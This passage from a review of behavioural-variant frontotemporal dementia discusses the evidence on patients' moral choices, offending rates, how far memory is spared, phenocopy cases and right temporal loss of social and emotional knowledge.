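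On brain scans, a lower κ for harming others was associated with a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and orbitofrontal region, especially near the midline at the very front of the brain. The association on the left was similar but just missed statistical significance, so the study is weak evidence that the right side matters more.

Most of these analyses pooled the two diagnoses. People with bvFTD differ from people with Alzheimer's disease in many ways, which could produce some of the correlations, although the link with callousness also held within the bvFTD group. The study had no healthy participants, so it cannot show how far the patients' choices were from normal. The shocks were also imaginary, and a person who accepts them for a stranger might refuse real ones.

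### Moral dilemmas

Capitani and colleagues found 17 studies of moral decisions in neurodegenerative disease, 12 of which included people with bvFTD. They conclude that these patients consistently lean towards utilitarian choices because the thought of causing harm provokes too little emotion to stop them.

Some studies support this. In one, people with bvFTD were more willing than healthy people or people with Alzheimer's disease to harm someone directly, and showed less bodily arousal when they considered it. In another, 26 people with frontotemporal dementia still knew moral norms and judged impersonal dilemmas normally, but had trouble with quick judgments that depend on emotion. Patients with vmPFC damage show a similar pattern.

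Other results do not fit so well. In one of the larger studies, 26 people with bvFTD made much the same choices as healthy people but felt differently afterwards, with 61.5% reporting that they felt "extremely good" about their decisions in the hardest dilemmas. In a study of only seven patients, those who gave utilitarian answers seemed motivated by kindness and a wish to help, as Mr. U was. The evidence that patients feel differently about moral choices is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they choose differently, and a utilitarian answer does not prove that a patient has stopped caring about people.

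bvFTD may also affect moral judgment more widely than vmPFC damage does. In the study by Koenigs and colleagues, vmPFC patients always rejected harming someone when there was no good reason for it, but 13 people with bvFTD gave more utilitarian answers than healthy people even in dilemmas of this easier kind. Patients with either condition are too lenient towards people who try to harm someone and fail. People with bvFTD are also too harsh towards people who cause harm by accident, which the vmPFC patients tested by Young and colleagues were not. They seem to give intentions too little weight in both directions.

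### How often patients break the law

Estimates of criminal behaviour in bvFTD vary widely, mainly because researchers count different acts in different groups of people. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies and found an average rate of 52.8% in bvFTD and 12.3% in Alzheimer's disease. In studies that used the same method for both diseases, the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's. The pooled studies covered more than 236,000 people, but only 339 of them had a specific diagnosis of bvFTD.

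The word "criminal" covers a great deal here. It includes homicide, but also speeding, refusing to pay and urinating in public, and many of the acts never led to a charge. Most were minor. The table shows how much the rates depend on the sample and the definition:

| Sample and measure | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| 14 pooled studies, with varying definitions (Schroeter and colleagues) | 52.8% (bvFTD only) | 12.3% |
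| Retrospective study from 2015 | 37.4% (bvFTD only) | 7.7% |
| Swedish brain bank, any criminal behaviour in medical records | 42.0% (all types) | 14.9% |
| Swedish brain bank, contact with the police because of such behaviour | 15.1% (all types) | 2.0% |
| Finnish police register, offences after diagnosis | Men 7.2%, women 2.0% (all types) | Men 2.8%, women 0.4% |

The figures for the 2015 study and the Finnish register come from *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* (Veggi and Roveta, 2025). The Swedish study is *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues, 2019). The researchers read the medical records of 119 people with frontotemporal disease and 101 with Alzheimer's disease. The diagnoses were unusually reliable because all had been confirmed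 after death, but the researchers knew each person's diagnosis as they read. They also left out physical aggression, which they had studied separately.

Records showed traffic offences for 18.5% of the frontotemporal group and theft for 13.4%, compared with 2.0% for each in the Alzheimer's group. Among those who offended, 82% in the frontotemporal group and 53% in the Alzheimer's group did so more than once. Several people with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that their behaviour was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses for it. Like EVR, they kept some knowledge of how to behave, but it did not guide what they did.

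Clinic samples probably overstate the rates of criminal behaviour in bvFTD. Veggi and Roveta cite a finding that 14% of people with the condition were first referred for diagnosis because of criminal conduct, and patients who don't break the law may never reach a specialist. National registers avoid this problem but miss conduct that nobody reports to the police.

In Finland, people with frontotemporal dementia committed more offences than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, the rate fell to the general population's level in women and below it in men. Increasing disability probably explains part of the fall, and relatives may also take away car keys and bank cards once they know about the illness.

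Despite these problems, every comparison in the table shows a difference in the same direction. General cognitive decline cannot explain this difference, since Alzheimer's disease causes that too. Offences in Alzheimer's disease also tend to have other causes. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* gives the examples of forgetting to pay a bill and causing an accident in confusing traffic. A person can do either without caring any less about others.

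### Apathy, disinhibition and loss of empathy

Even within bvFTD, the same act can have different causes. Suppose a driver knocks a cyclist off his bicycle and does not stop.

If apathy is the cause, the driver may realise that the cyclist is hurt and even feel sorry for him, but lack the initiative to act. He would probably pull over if a passenger told him to. He is likely to neglect his own affairs too, and may leave the dent in his car unrepaired for months.

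A disinhibited driver may have plenty of energy and some concern for the cyclist, but he is on his way to buy a burger and cannot put it off. He may be upset about the accident once he has eaten. His impulses often harm him too, for example when he gambles away his savings.

A driver who has lost empathy may be able to stop, but the cyclist's injury gives him no reason to. He might pull over if he saw a police car behind him. If he is also insensitive to bad outcomes in general, as the shock experiment suggests some patients are, he may not stop even then.

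Most patients have more than one of these problems. In the Sydney clinic, 89 of the 110 patients had apathy together with disinhibition, loss of empathy or both. Only eight had disinhibition and loss of empathy without apathy. Piguet and colleagues take the rarity of this combination as a sign that the features share a biological basis.

The numbers do not support that conclusion. About 11% of the patients had no apathy, 83% had lost empathy and 81% were disinhibited. If the three features were unrelated, the expected number of patients with lost empathy and disinhibition but no apathy would be 0.109 × 0.827 × 0.809 × 110, which is also about eight. The combination is rare because few patients lack apathy. The features may still share a cause, but these figures are equally compatible with separate problems that are each very common in bvFTD.

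## How much memory survives in behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia

For decades, doctors used memory to tell bvFTD from Alzheimer's disease. If a patient behaved badly but remembered recent events, they considered bvFTD more likely. Yet memory problems appear in the earliest accounts of frontotemporal disease. Three of the first five patients described by Arnold Pick, for whom the condition was originally named Pick's disease, had trouble with episodic memory, according to Bertoux, Flanagan and colleagues in *Structural anatomical investigation of long-term memory deficit in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*.

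### How diagnosis selects patients with good memories

The belief that memory is spared shaped the diagnostic criteria. Hornberger and Piguet recount in *Episodic memory in frontotemporal dementia* (2012) that earlier criteria listed amnesia as a reason to rule the disease out. The less strict 2011 criteria mention relatively spared memory in only one of their six features, so someone with severe amnesia can still qualify on behaviour alone. In practice, many doctors still take a poor memory score as a sign of Alzheimer's.

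Suppose a 60-year-old woman has become tactless and forgets conversations within an hour. If her doctor diagnoses Alzheimer's because of the forgetting, she will not enter a study of bvFTD. The study may then find that people with bvFTD have fairly good memories, partly because doctors gave patients with bad memories a different diagnosis.

Conversely, some people diagnosed with bvFTD, including several in the Sydney study, turn out to have Alzheimer's disease, and including them could make memory in bvFTD look worse than it is. But misdiagnosis cannot explain all the memory problems, because researchers have also found them in patients whose frontotemporal disease was confirmed after death.

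At their first visit to the Sydney clinic, 69 of the 110 patients had impaired episodic memory. Piguet and colleagues found no other cognitive problem in 11 of them. These patients had been ill for an average of 4.4 years, so the figures do not measure memory at the start of the disease.

### Phenocopy patients

Some studies found nearly normal memory in bvFTD and others found severe impairment. Hornberger, Piguet and colleagues suspected that the samples mixed two kinds of patient (*How preserved is episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia?*, 2010). They divided people with a clinical diagnosis of bvFTD into 50 who got worse over time and 39 who stayed stable, known as "phenocopy" patients. They compared both groups with 64 people with Alzheimer's disease and 64 healthy people.

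The patients who got worse did about as badly on most memory tests as people with early Alzheimer's, and so did the ten whose frontotemporal disease had been confirmed by pathologists. The phenocopy patients did significantly better than either group. *Neural correlates of episodic memory in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Pennington, Hodges and Hornberger, 2011), a smaller study, found that phenocopy patients' memory was similar to healthy people's.

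Mixing the groups hides the impairment, as hypothetical scores show. If healthy people and phenocopy patients recall ten words on average, and patients with progressive disease recall five, the average for all 89 patients is (50 × 5 + 39 × 10) ÷ 89, or about 7.2 words. The combined average is less than three words below the healthy average, although patients with progressive disease recall five fewer words than healthy people.

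The size of this error varies from study to study. Valente, Caramelli and colleagues (2019), in *Phenocopy syndrome of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, reviewed 31 studies and found that phenocopy patients made up from 0% to 52% of each sample. Nearly all the phenocopy patients were men.

Phenocopy patients best fit the popular picture of changed character with intact memory, but they are poor evidence about brain damage because nobody knows what causes their condition. In one study that Valente and colleagues describe, about 85% of them had psychiatric or psychological conditions, compared with 47% of people with bvFTD. Only four had undergone an autopsy, which showed frontotemporal disease in two and no degenerative disease in the others. A few apparently stable patients carry a mutation that causes frontotemporal dementia, so they may have a very slow form of it.

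Memory complaints alone cannot show which condition a patient has. *Towards uniformity in bvFTD Phenocopy Syndrome* (Vanneste, Duits and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 50 specialists, who considered such complaints common in phenocopy patients too. Most recommended following a patient for at least two years before using the phenocopy label.

### The size of the impairment

Poos, Jiskoot and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic Review of Memory Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, pooled 16 studies that compared people with bvFTD to healthy people and 20 that compared them to people with Alzheimer's. They reported each difference as an effect size, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A negative effect size means the people with bvFTD did worse.

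| Kind of memory | bvFTD compared with healthy people | bvFTD compared with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (holding a few items in mind) | −0.83 | 0.06 |
| Learning new material | −1.22 | 1.00 |
| Recalling it | −1.15 | 1.22 |
| Recognising it | −1.08 | 0.66 |
| Overall | −1.10 | 0.85 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −1.10 means the average patient scores below about 86% of healthy people. That is a large impairment, though smaller than in Alzheimer's. Between 37% and 62% of scores on the episodic tests overlap between the two diseases, so a doctor cannot reliably tell which one a patient has from a memory test alone.

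Hornberger and colleagues found a smaller gap between the diseases than Poos and colleagues did. Phenocopy patients could account for some of the difference between the two findings, since Poos and colleagues did not analyse them separately in the pooled studies. Poos and colleagues think selection by diagnosis probably raised the bvFTD scores too, in which case the true impairment is larger than they reported.

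### Failing to find a memory and failing to store it

A person may fail to recall a word because he never stored it properly or because he cannot retrieve it. Many researchers attributed poor recall in bvFTD to failed retrieval. On this view, frontal damage leaves the patient without a good strategy for learning or for searching his memory, but the hippocampus still stores what he learns.

The Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test can help separate the two. The person learns 16 words, each with a category, such as "fish" for "herring". The examiner immediately tests him with the categories as cues to check that he has taken the words in. He then tries to recall the list three times. Each time, he first says all the words he can (free recall), and the examiner then gives him the category of each word he missed (cued recall). He tries again after half an hour. Some versions end with a recognition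 test, in which he picks out the original words from a longer list.

Suppose an invented patient, Peter, gets these results after the delay:

| What happens | Example | Number of words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter recalls the word unaided | Herring | 5 | He stored it and can find it |
| He recalls it when he hears the category | Violin, after "musical instrument" | 6 | He stored it but could not find it unaided |
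| He only recognises it on the longer list | Daisy | 2 | He has a weak memory of it, or guessed |
| He does not recognise it | Hammer | 3 | He probably did not keep it |

Peter recalled 5 words without cues and 6 more with them, so his free recall score is 5 and his total score is 11. If his only problem were a poor search strategy, he should have recalled nearly all of the 11 words he missed at first once he was given cues, but he recalled only 6. Peter therefore seems to have trouble with both retrieval and storage. If he had taken only a free recall test, he would have scored 5 whichever problem he had.

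Macchitella, Tosi and colleagues (2023), in *Genuine Memory Deficits as Assessed by the Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test*, pooled 16 studies that used this test. Compared with healthy people, the effect sizes for bvFTD were −1.98 for free recall and −1.27 for the total score on the immediate trials, and −2.19 and −1.25 after a delay. Cues therefore helped, which suggests that retrieval is part of the problem. If it were the only problem, the total score should have been close to normal.

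People with bvFTD outscored people with Alzheimer's by about one standard deviation, whether or not the score included words recalled with cues. If the main problem were retrieval in bvFTD and storage in Alzheimer's, cues should have widened the gap. Macchitella and colleagues conclude that both problems occur in both diseases. Like Poos and colleagues, they regard their estimate of the impairment in bvFTD as a lower limit, because the criteria may have excluded patients with the worst memories.

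These averages may combine two groups. Bertoux and colleagues called a patient amnestic if his total score was in the lowest 10% for healthy people of his age, sex and education. By this standard, 43% of their 35 bvFTD patients were amnestic, compared with 85% of their 34 Alzheimer's patients. *So Close Yet So Far* reports a similar split, with 33 amnestic patients out of 71. Spinal fluid tests had pointed away from Alzheimer's in about 61% of that sample, so misdiagnosis is unlikely to be the main reason for the result. More than half of the bvFTD patients in each study stored new words well enough not to count as amnestic, though some may still have had difficulty recalling them without help.

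Recognition tests can make memory look better than it is, because a patient who says "yes" to every word, including the new ones, will correctly identify all the original ones. *False Recognition in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports that people with bvFTD recognised about as many of the original words as healthy people did. When the researchers corrected for words that patients wrongly claimed to have heard, the bvFTD and Alzheimer's groups were equally impaired. Disinhibited patients may say "yes" too readily, so it is hard to know how much of this error comes from poor memory.

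### The frontal lobes and the hippocampus

The brain scans also suggest more than one cause of poor recall. In *Contrasting Prefrontal Cortex Contributions to Episodic Memory Dysfunction*, Wong, Flanagan and colleagues (2014) tested recall of a word list and a complicated drawing. The 22 people with bvFTD scored on average 38% of the healthy average, and the 32 people with Alzheimer's scored 21%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In bvFTD, patients with poorer recall tended to have more shrinkage in both the vmPFC and the outer prefrontal cortex. In Alzheimer's, poorer recall was linked only to shrinkage in the outer part.

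Damage to the vmPFC may therefore worsen memory as well as conduct in bvFTD, but frontal damage does not fully explain the memory problems. Bertoux and colleagues had two raters who did not know the diagnoses judge shrinkage on brain scans. In bvFTD, shrinkage at the front of the prefrontal cortex and in and around the hippocampus predicted free recall and total scores. The hippocampus was only slightly more shrunken in Alzheimer's than in bvFTD.

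These are correlations, and a region may shrink alongside the one responsible for the poor memory. However, 13 of the Sydney patients had poor memory without poor executive function, which is hard to explain if memory fails only because patients cannot organise a search of their memory.

Genes may explain some of the variation between patients. Poos and colleagues cite a study in which 89% of people with frontotemporal dementia caused by a mutation in the *GRN* gene had problems with episodic memory, perhaps because the gene is especially active in the hippocampus. Another study reported similar problems in people with a *C9orf72* mutation, the most common mutation in the Sydney sample.

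### Memory for one's own past

There is less evidence on autobiographical memory, which word lists do not test, and it does not show that bvFTD leaves this memory intact. Wong and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people with bvFTD had trouble recalling their own past. One study linked this to poor executive function and another to the vmPFC. A patient may therefore still have memories that he cannot easily retrieve or put in order, but trouble describing an event such as his wedding does not prove that he still has the memory.

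Valente and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven people with progressive bvFTD had difficulty remembering both when and where they had come across test items, while 12 phenocopy patients had difficulty remembering only when. So even phenocopy patients may have a mild memory problem that ordinary tests miss.

Patients may seem to have better memories in conversation than on tests. The patients Hornberger and colleagues studied scored poorly on memory tests but were still well oriented, meaning that they knew such things as the date and where they were. A family could easily take this as a sign that memory is intact. Orientation does not always survive, however, and Bertoux and colleagues list disorientation among the problems that other researchers have found in bvFTD.

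### What survives at each stage

The best evidence for spared memory comes from early in the illness. In *Cognition and neuropsychiatry in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia by disease stage*, Ranasinghe, Rankin and colleagues (2016) grouped patients by dementia severity. The table gives each group's average scores in standard deviations from the healthy average, with scores below −1.5 counting as impaired. The last column is for people with very mild Alzheimer's.

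| Test | Very mild bvFTD | Mild bvFTD | Moderate bvFTD | Very mild Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling words after ten minutes | −1.1 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Recognising the words | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Drawing a figure from memory | −1.1 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −2.3 |

People with very mild bvFTD already had severe behavioural symptoms, but their average memory scores were in the low-normal range. People at the moderate stage recalled words almost as poorly as people with very mild Alzheimer's. Only 41 people were at the very mild stage of bvFTD, and most of the comparison is between different people rather than the same people over time. The severity rating is also partly based on memory, so patients with better memories were more likely to be rated very mild.

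Semantic memory may not be fully intact even at the very mild stage, when the average score for naming pictures was −3.6, far below the scores for episodic memory. Patients may have lost some knowledge of the objects or just struggled to find the words.

In progressive bvFTD, serious changes in conduct can appear while the average patient's ability to learn and recall new material is only slightly below normal. Among patients diagnosed at specialist clinics, roughly half can still store new words adequately, though many need cues to recall them. By the moderate stage, the average patient has impaired recall and recognition. Memory typically stays normal for years only in phenocopy patients, most of whom may not have a degenerative disease.

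## How right temporal disease removes knowledge of people and emotions

Some patients with very mild bvFTD may already be losing semantic memory. When frontotemporal dementia starts at the front of the right temporal lobe, this loss is often central to the illness. The loss particularly affects socioemotional knowledge, which is semantic memory for people, emotional expressions, social concepts and norms.

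One woman with this condition recognised her grandson in his mechanic's overalls but not in ordinary clothes, and could identify the local priest only when he wore his black cassock. Ulugut, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, describe her as using general knowledge she still had, such as what mechanics wear, to make up for lost knowledge of particular people. Even after working out who someone was, she could not describe her feelings about them.

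### Three names for the syndrome

Doctors have not agreed on a name for this condition. "Right temporal variant" refers to where the brain has shrunk most, and "semantic behavioural variant" refers to the combination of lost knowledge and changed behaviour. "Right semantic dementia" implies that the condition is a form of semantic dementia, an older diagnosis for people who gradually lose their knowledge of words, objects and people as the front of both temporal lobes shrinks.

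Most patients with semantic dementia have more shrinkage on the left, and often have trouble with words first. Many doctors now call their condition "semantic variant primary progressive aphasia". Aphasia is a disorder of language, so this label does not suit someone whose first problem is recognising her grandson. Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues (2025), in *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy*, use the three names for the right-sided condition as synonyms. However, "right semantic dementia" implies that the right-sided and left-sided conditions are the same disease, which some specialists dispute.

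### The working group's 360 patients

An international working group formed in 2020 to define the syndrome. *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right anterior temporal predominance* (Ulugut, Bertoux and colleagues, 2024) is the largest series so far, with the records of 360 patients from 18 centres in 12 countries. Patients were included if their scans showed more shrinkage at the front of the right temporal lobe than in the left temporal lobe or the frontal lobes. They had been ill for an average of three and a half years.

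| Symptom at the first visit | Patients | Example from the case notes |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rigidity or preoccupations | 78% | Wearing only blue and eating only pasta every Monday |
| Disinhibited or inappropriate behaviour | 74% | Staring at strangers to see whether she knew them |
| Trouble with landmarks, tastes, smells, sounds or bodily sensations | 74% | Drinking from a bottle of soap |
| Difficulty naming things or finding words | 70% | Struggling for the names of relatives and foods |
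| Memory deficit | 67% | Remembering breakfast but not the September 11 attacks |
| Apathy | 65% | Leaving every social club but still gardening alone |
| Loss of empathy | 65% | Asking for a ham sandwich while his wife was crying |
| Difficulty recognising faces | 60% | Failing to recognise famous people on television |

Several of these examples could belong in a different row. The woman who stared at strangers seemed disinhibited, but she was trying to find out whether she knew them. Similarly, a relative may report a memory problem when the patient has lost knowledge. Some patients remembered their breakfast perfectly but forgot the details of a birthday party they had attended the night before, which is hard to remember if you do not know who the guests are. Lost knowledge cannot explain every memory problem, because some patients also forgot appointments, and from about a fifth to more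 than four fifths did badly on memory tests, depending on the test.

A minority of the patients took tests of social understanding. In one, 24 patients watched actors and had to say what the actors meant. When the actors were sincere, the patients scored an average of 16.0 out of 20, close to the 16.7 of healthy people. When the actors were sarcastic, the patients averaged 4.7 and healthy people 17.6. The patients apparently understood the words but not the tone of voice or facial expression that reversed their meaning. They also had more trouble working out what someone felt (12.3 out of 16, against 14.6 for healthy people) than what someone believed (14.8 against 15.1), though only nine patients took the emotion test and 15 the belief test.

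The percentages in the table come from old case notes, so they partly reflect what each doctor thought to ask. There was also no comparison group with another form of dementia. Ulugut (2025), in *Clinical Recognition of Frontotemporal Dementia with Right Anterior Temporal Predominance*, reports that only 67 of the 360 patients had genetic or pathological confirmation of frontotemporal disease, and that 21 tested positive for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Only four patients had no visible shrinkage in the left temporal lobe or the frontal lobes, so damage outside the right temporal lobe may have caused some of the symptoms.

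### The consensus statement of December 2025

The working group then reviewed the published cases and asked more than 100 specialists to agree on how to describe them. In the resulting statement, Ulugut and colleagues sort the symptoms into three domains:

- **Knowledge of non-verbal information:** patients lose knowledge of such things as faces, voices, landmarks, flavours, emotional expressions and social cues.
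- **Socioemotional behaviour:** patients express emotion differently, react to people differently and become less motivated to see them.
- **Priorities:** patients focus intensely on a few interests and change their tastes in food, clothes or colours.

The statement also replaces the familiar terms "loss of empathy" with "altered emotional expression", "disinhibition" with "altered social reaction", and "apathy" with "altered motivation for social interactions". The specialists wanted terms that describe what an observer can see without assuming a cause. For example, a clinician may describe a man who drinks soap as disinhibited, even though he drank it because he no longer knows what soap is, not because he failed to restrain himself.

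This is an improvement for disinhibition and apathy, but "altered emotional expression" is a poor substitute for "loss of empathy". A husband who asks for a sandwich while his wife is crying may have an unusual facial expression, but his wife is troubled by his failure to respond to her. The specialists did not agree on a name for the syndrome or on diagnostic criteria, and they left open whether loss of knowledge alone explains the patients' altered emotional reactions.

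### How a tearful face loses its meaning

The semantic hub account explains how losing knowledge could change the way a person treats others. In this account, separate brain regions handle how things look, sound, smell and so on, and the front parts of the two temporal lobes act as a hub that combines this information into concepts. The concept of sadness, for example, connects tears, a lowered voice, the word "sad" and the kinds of events that make people sad.

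Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024), in *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, give the example of a grandparent hugging an upset child. The response depends on several pieces of knowledge:

1. The grandmother sees the child's wet cheeks and hears the sobbing.
2. She recognises the child as her grandson.
3. She knows that tears and sobs mean he is upset.
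4. She knows that a grandmother comforts an upset grandchild, so she hugs him.

A grandmother with right temporal disease may no longer know what tears mean. She still sees her grandson's wet cheeks, but they give her no reason to hug him. If she instead understands tears but cannot tell her grandson from other children, she may hug a stranger's crying child. The same disease can therefore make her seem cold in one situation and overfamiliar in another.

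A person whose salience network is failing may know that someone is distressed but be unmoved, whereas on the hub account the grandmother might be moved if she knew. In one study described in the consensus statement, emotional scenes still changed the heart rate of patients with temporal lobe disease but had less effect in people with bvFTD, which supports this contrast. However, another study found that people with right temporal disease were poor at sensing signals from their own bodies, so their emotional feelings may not be normal either.

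There is good evidence that patients lose more than the ability to see faces properly. Many can tell whether two photographs show the same face but cannot identify the person by face or voice. Names often help. One man identified only six of 20 famous monuments from photographs, but 17 when he heard their names. He could still find his way around his home town by reading street signs and restaurant names.

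Hearing the monuments' names helped this man, which suggests that he still knew something about them. He seems to have lost the visual part of that knowledge, or the ability to retrieve it from a picture. Patients with more shrinkage on the left tend instead to identify people better from pictures than from names. Many researchers conclude that the right temporal lobe matters more for non-verbal knowledge and the left for verbal knowledge. Some go further and propose that the right temporal lobe specialises in social knowledge.

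### Social knowledge and its control

Rouse and his colleagues at Cambridge think both temporal lobes support a single store of knowledge about people, tools, animals and everything else. They reject the idea that the right lobe specialises in social knowledge. In their model, appropriate behaviour also requires "social control", which means choosing a response that suits the situation, weighing its consequences and holding back other responses. Social control depends on the prefrontal cortex, especially its orbital and medial parts.

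The model predicts that people with semantic dementia behave inappropriately mainly because they have lost social knowledge, and people with bvFTD mainly because they cannot use it well. EVR could explain how to handle social situations but managed his own life badly, which fits the idea of impaired control. Rouse and colleagues also describe a study in which people with bvFTD were less able than healthy people to adjust how close they stood to someone depending on whether that person was a stranger or a relative.

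Different causes can produce the same behaviour. Monkeys lose their fear of predators after surgeons remove the front of both temporal lobes, and also after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. A monkey with the temporal lobe damage may no longer know what a snake is, while one with orbitofrontal damage may know but fail to use the knowledge.

In *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection*, Rouse, Halai and colleagues (2024) tested social and non-social knowledge in the same people to find out whether social knowledge can fail separately. The participants were 26 people with bvFTD, 22 with semantic dementia, 18 who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy, and 19 healthy people. They matched words of similar meaning in two tests, one of social concepts and one of non-social concepts. The words in the two tests were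 about equally common and equally easy to picture. Other tests covered faces, emotions, sarcasm and social norms.

| Test (maximum score) | Healthy | bvFTD | Semantic dementia | Left lobe surgery | Right lobe surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social words (36) | 33.9 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Non-social words (36) | 35.6 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Complex emotions (23) | 18.5 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
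| Social norms (22) | 20.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 19.4 | 19.9 |

In the patients with dementia, overall scores for social and non-social knowledge correlated at .85. Some of this correlation probably reflects severity, because people with advanced disease do badly on almost any test. But no patient had a selective loss of social words. Semantic scores were lower in patients who had lost more tissue from the two temporal lobes combined, whichever side had shrunk more. The surgical patients had only mild problems, and losing the right lobe did not impair social knowledge more than losing the left.

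These results are strong evidence against a store of purely social knowledge in the right temporal lobe, but only seven people had surgery on the right, and years of epilepsy may have changed how their brains were organised. There were also few patients with mainly right-sided shrinkage, only three of the 21 with semantic dementia in a later paper on largely the same patients.

The table also shows that the division between knowledge and control is less clear than in the model. People with bvFTD knew no more about social norms than people with semantic dementia, and were only slightly better at recognising complex emotions. By the time they took these tests, about six years into the illness, many had probably lost some knowledge as well as control.

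### What lost knowledge fails to predict

If lost knowledge causes inappropriate behaviour, patients who know less should behave worse. Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, using reports from the relatives and carers of 47 patients. Neither the patients' semantic scores, which included tests of social knowledge, nor shrinkage of the front of the temporal lobes predicted any of the three main kinds of behavioural change: apathy, challenging behaviour and problems with daily activities. Apathy was worse in patients with poor executive function and with more shrinkage in the anterior cingulate cortex.

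This counts against the model's explanation of behaviour in semantic dementia. Rouse and colleagues reply that their tests of emotion, sarcasm and recognition of people already measure social ability directly. But a poor score on such a test shows only that a patient has lost knowledge, not that the loss causes his behaviour at home.

Their other reply, that the questionnaires may mostly detect failures of control, is more convincing. Such questionnaires could miss behaviour that results from lost knowledge, such as ignoring a frown because the patient no longer understands it. Rouse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully cover loss of empathy, the change that lost knowledge of emotions should most clearly cause. The study therefore weakens the general claim that knowledge loss explains changed behaviour, but hardly tests the narrower claim that it explains loss of empathy.

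Lost knowledge also does not easily explain preoccupations, the most common symptom in the 360-patient series. It could explain why a patient listens only to a few songs, if those are the only ones he still understands, but not why a patient in one published case spent more than eight hours a day writing.

Another possibility is that the disease makes some undamaged brain networks more active. In their network study, Ulugut and colleagues scanned 22 patients and 48 healthy people at rest and measured the connections between brain regions by how closely their activity rose and fell together. In a network that includes the right temporal lobe, patients had weaker connections than healthy people, and the patients with the weakest connections tended to know least about famous faces and emotions (a correlation of .47). In a frontal network that the disease had largely spared, patients had unusually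 strong connections, and those with the strongest tended to be the most preoccupied (.63).

The researchers scored preoccupations from 0 to 4 using case notes, which is a crude measure, and a correlation in 22 people cannot establish cause. But the two results suggest that one disease can remove some of a person's knowledge and, through a different mechanism, intensify some of their interests.

### Whether right temporal disease is a distinct disease

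Earlier studies often compared patients chosen for right-sided shrinkage with patients chosen for the language symptoms of left-sided disease. This can exaggerate the difference between the groups, because it leaves out people with left-sided shrinkage whose main problem is behaviour. In *Frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, Thompson, Kobylecki and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using brain scans to choose both groups. An expert who did not know the patients' symptoms rated the shrinkage as greater on the right in 25 patients and on the left in 26.

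Changed personality or behaviour was among the main complaints of 84% of the right-sided group and 42% of the left-sided group. When doctors asked about specific symptoms, the groups overlapped much more:

| Symptom | Right, first visit | Left, first visit | Right, by follow-up | Left, by follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty recognising people | 68% | 39% | 76% | 65% |
| Difficulty finding words | 36% | 85% | 52% | 85% |
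| Preoccupations | 72% | 32% | 88% | 56% |
| Reduced empathy | 58% | 48% | 63% | 60% |
| Disinhibition | 56% | 46% | 64% | 65% |

The right-sided group was also more likely to be exuberant at the first visit (32% against 8%). Some patients enthused about the clinic's staff and even the test materials. Thompson and colleagues suggest that these patients experienced ordinary things as new, as a young child might, because they lacked the knowledge that makes such things familiar.

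Specialists who consider the right-sided condition a distinct disease point out that it has a wider range of genetic and pathological causes than semantic dementia. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to choosing patients by scan. They cite an earlier study in which right temporal shrinkage occurred in two syndromes. One resembled bvFTD and mostly involved abnormal tau protein, while the other was semantic dementia and involved the protein TDP-43. Selecting only people with semantic dementia would have made the cause look uniform.

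The Cambridge researchers also think left- and right-sided semantic dementia are the two ends of one spectrum. They suggest that patients with right-sided shrinkage behave worse partly because they reach a clinic later, with more shrinkage overall and more damage to the frontal lobes.

The case for a single disease is stronger for patients whose main problem is lost knowledge. All but one of the patients in the 2026 comparison had shrinkage on both sides, and many of the differences between the groups faded over time. But the comparison was too small to rule out moderate differences in empathy, and it included little genetic or pathological evidence of its own. A separate name may still help doctors recognise patients whose first symptom is a change in how they treat people.

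### Character that depends on knowledge

Some changes of character are themselves losses of knowledge. A man may have comforted his wife for 30 years because he cared about her and knew when she was upset. If he no longer knows what her tears mean, he will stop comforting her, even if he cares as much as before. His disposition to respond to her distress was part of his character, and he has lost it because it depended on that knowledge.

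His wife could partly test this by telling him in plain words that she is sad and would like him to sit with her. If he comes at once, much of his concern has probably survived. If he understands her but carries on making a sandwich, lost knowledge of facial expressions cannot fully explain his behaviour. The husband in the case notes could not understand why his wife was sad after a mass shooting. If he realised she was sad, lost knowledge explains his puzzlement better than it explains his request for a sandwich.

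Informants rated empathic concern much lower in 44 patients in the working group's series than in healthy people (16.1 versus 27.4). These ratings do not measure how many of the patients would have responded if someone had explained the situation.

Explanations can also stop working as the disease progresses. Telling a man that his remark humiliated a guest helps only if he still has some idea of what humiliation is. Otherwise, he cannot be sorry that he humiliated someone, though he may still be sorry that the guest left. Losing a concept therefore also removes some forms of concern that depend on it. The description "changed character with intact memory" fits people with right temporal disease only if "memory" means episodic memory, and even that is often already impaired when they first visit a clinic.

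## Why patients describe the person they used to be

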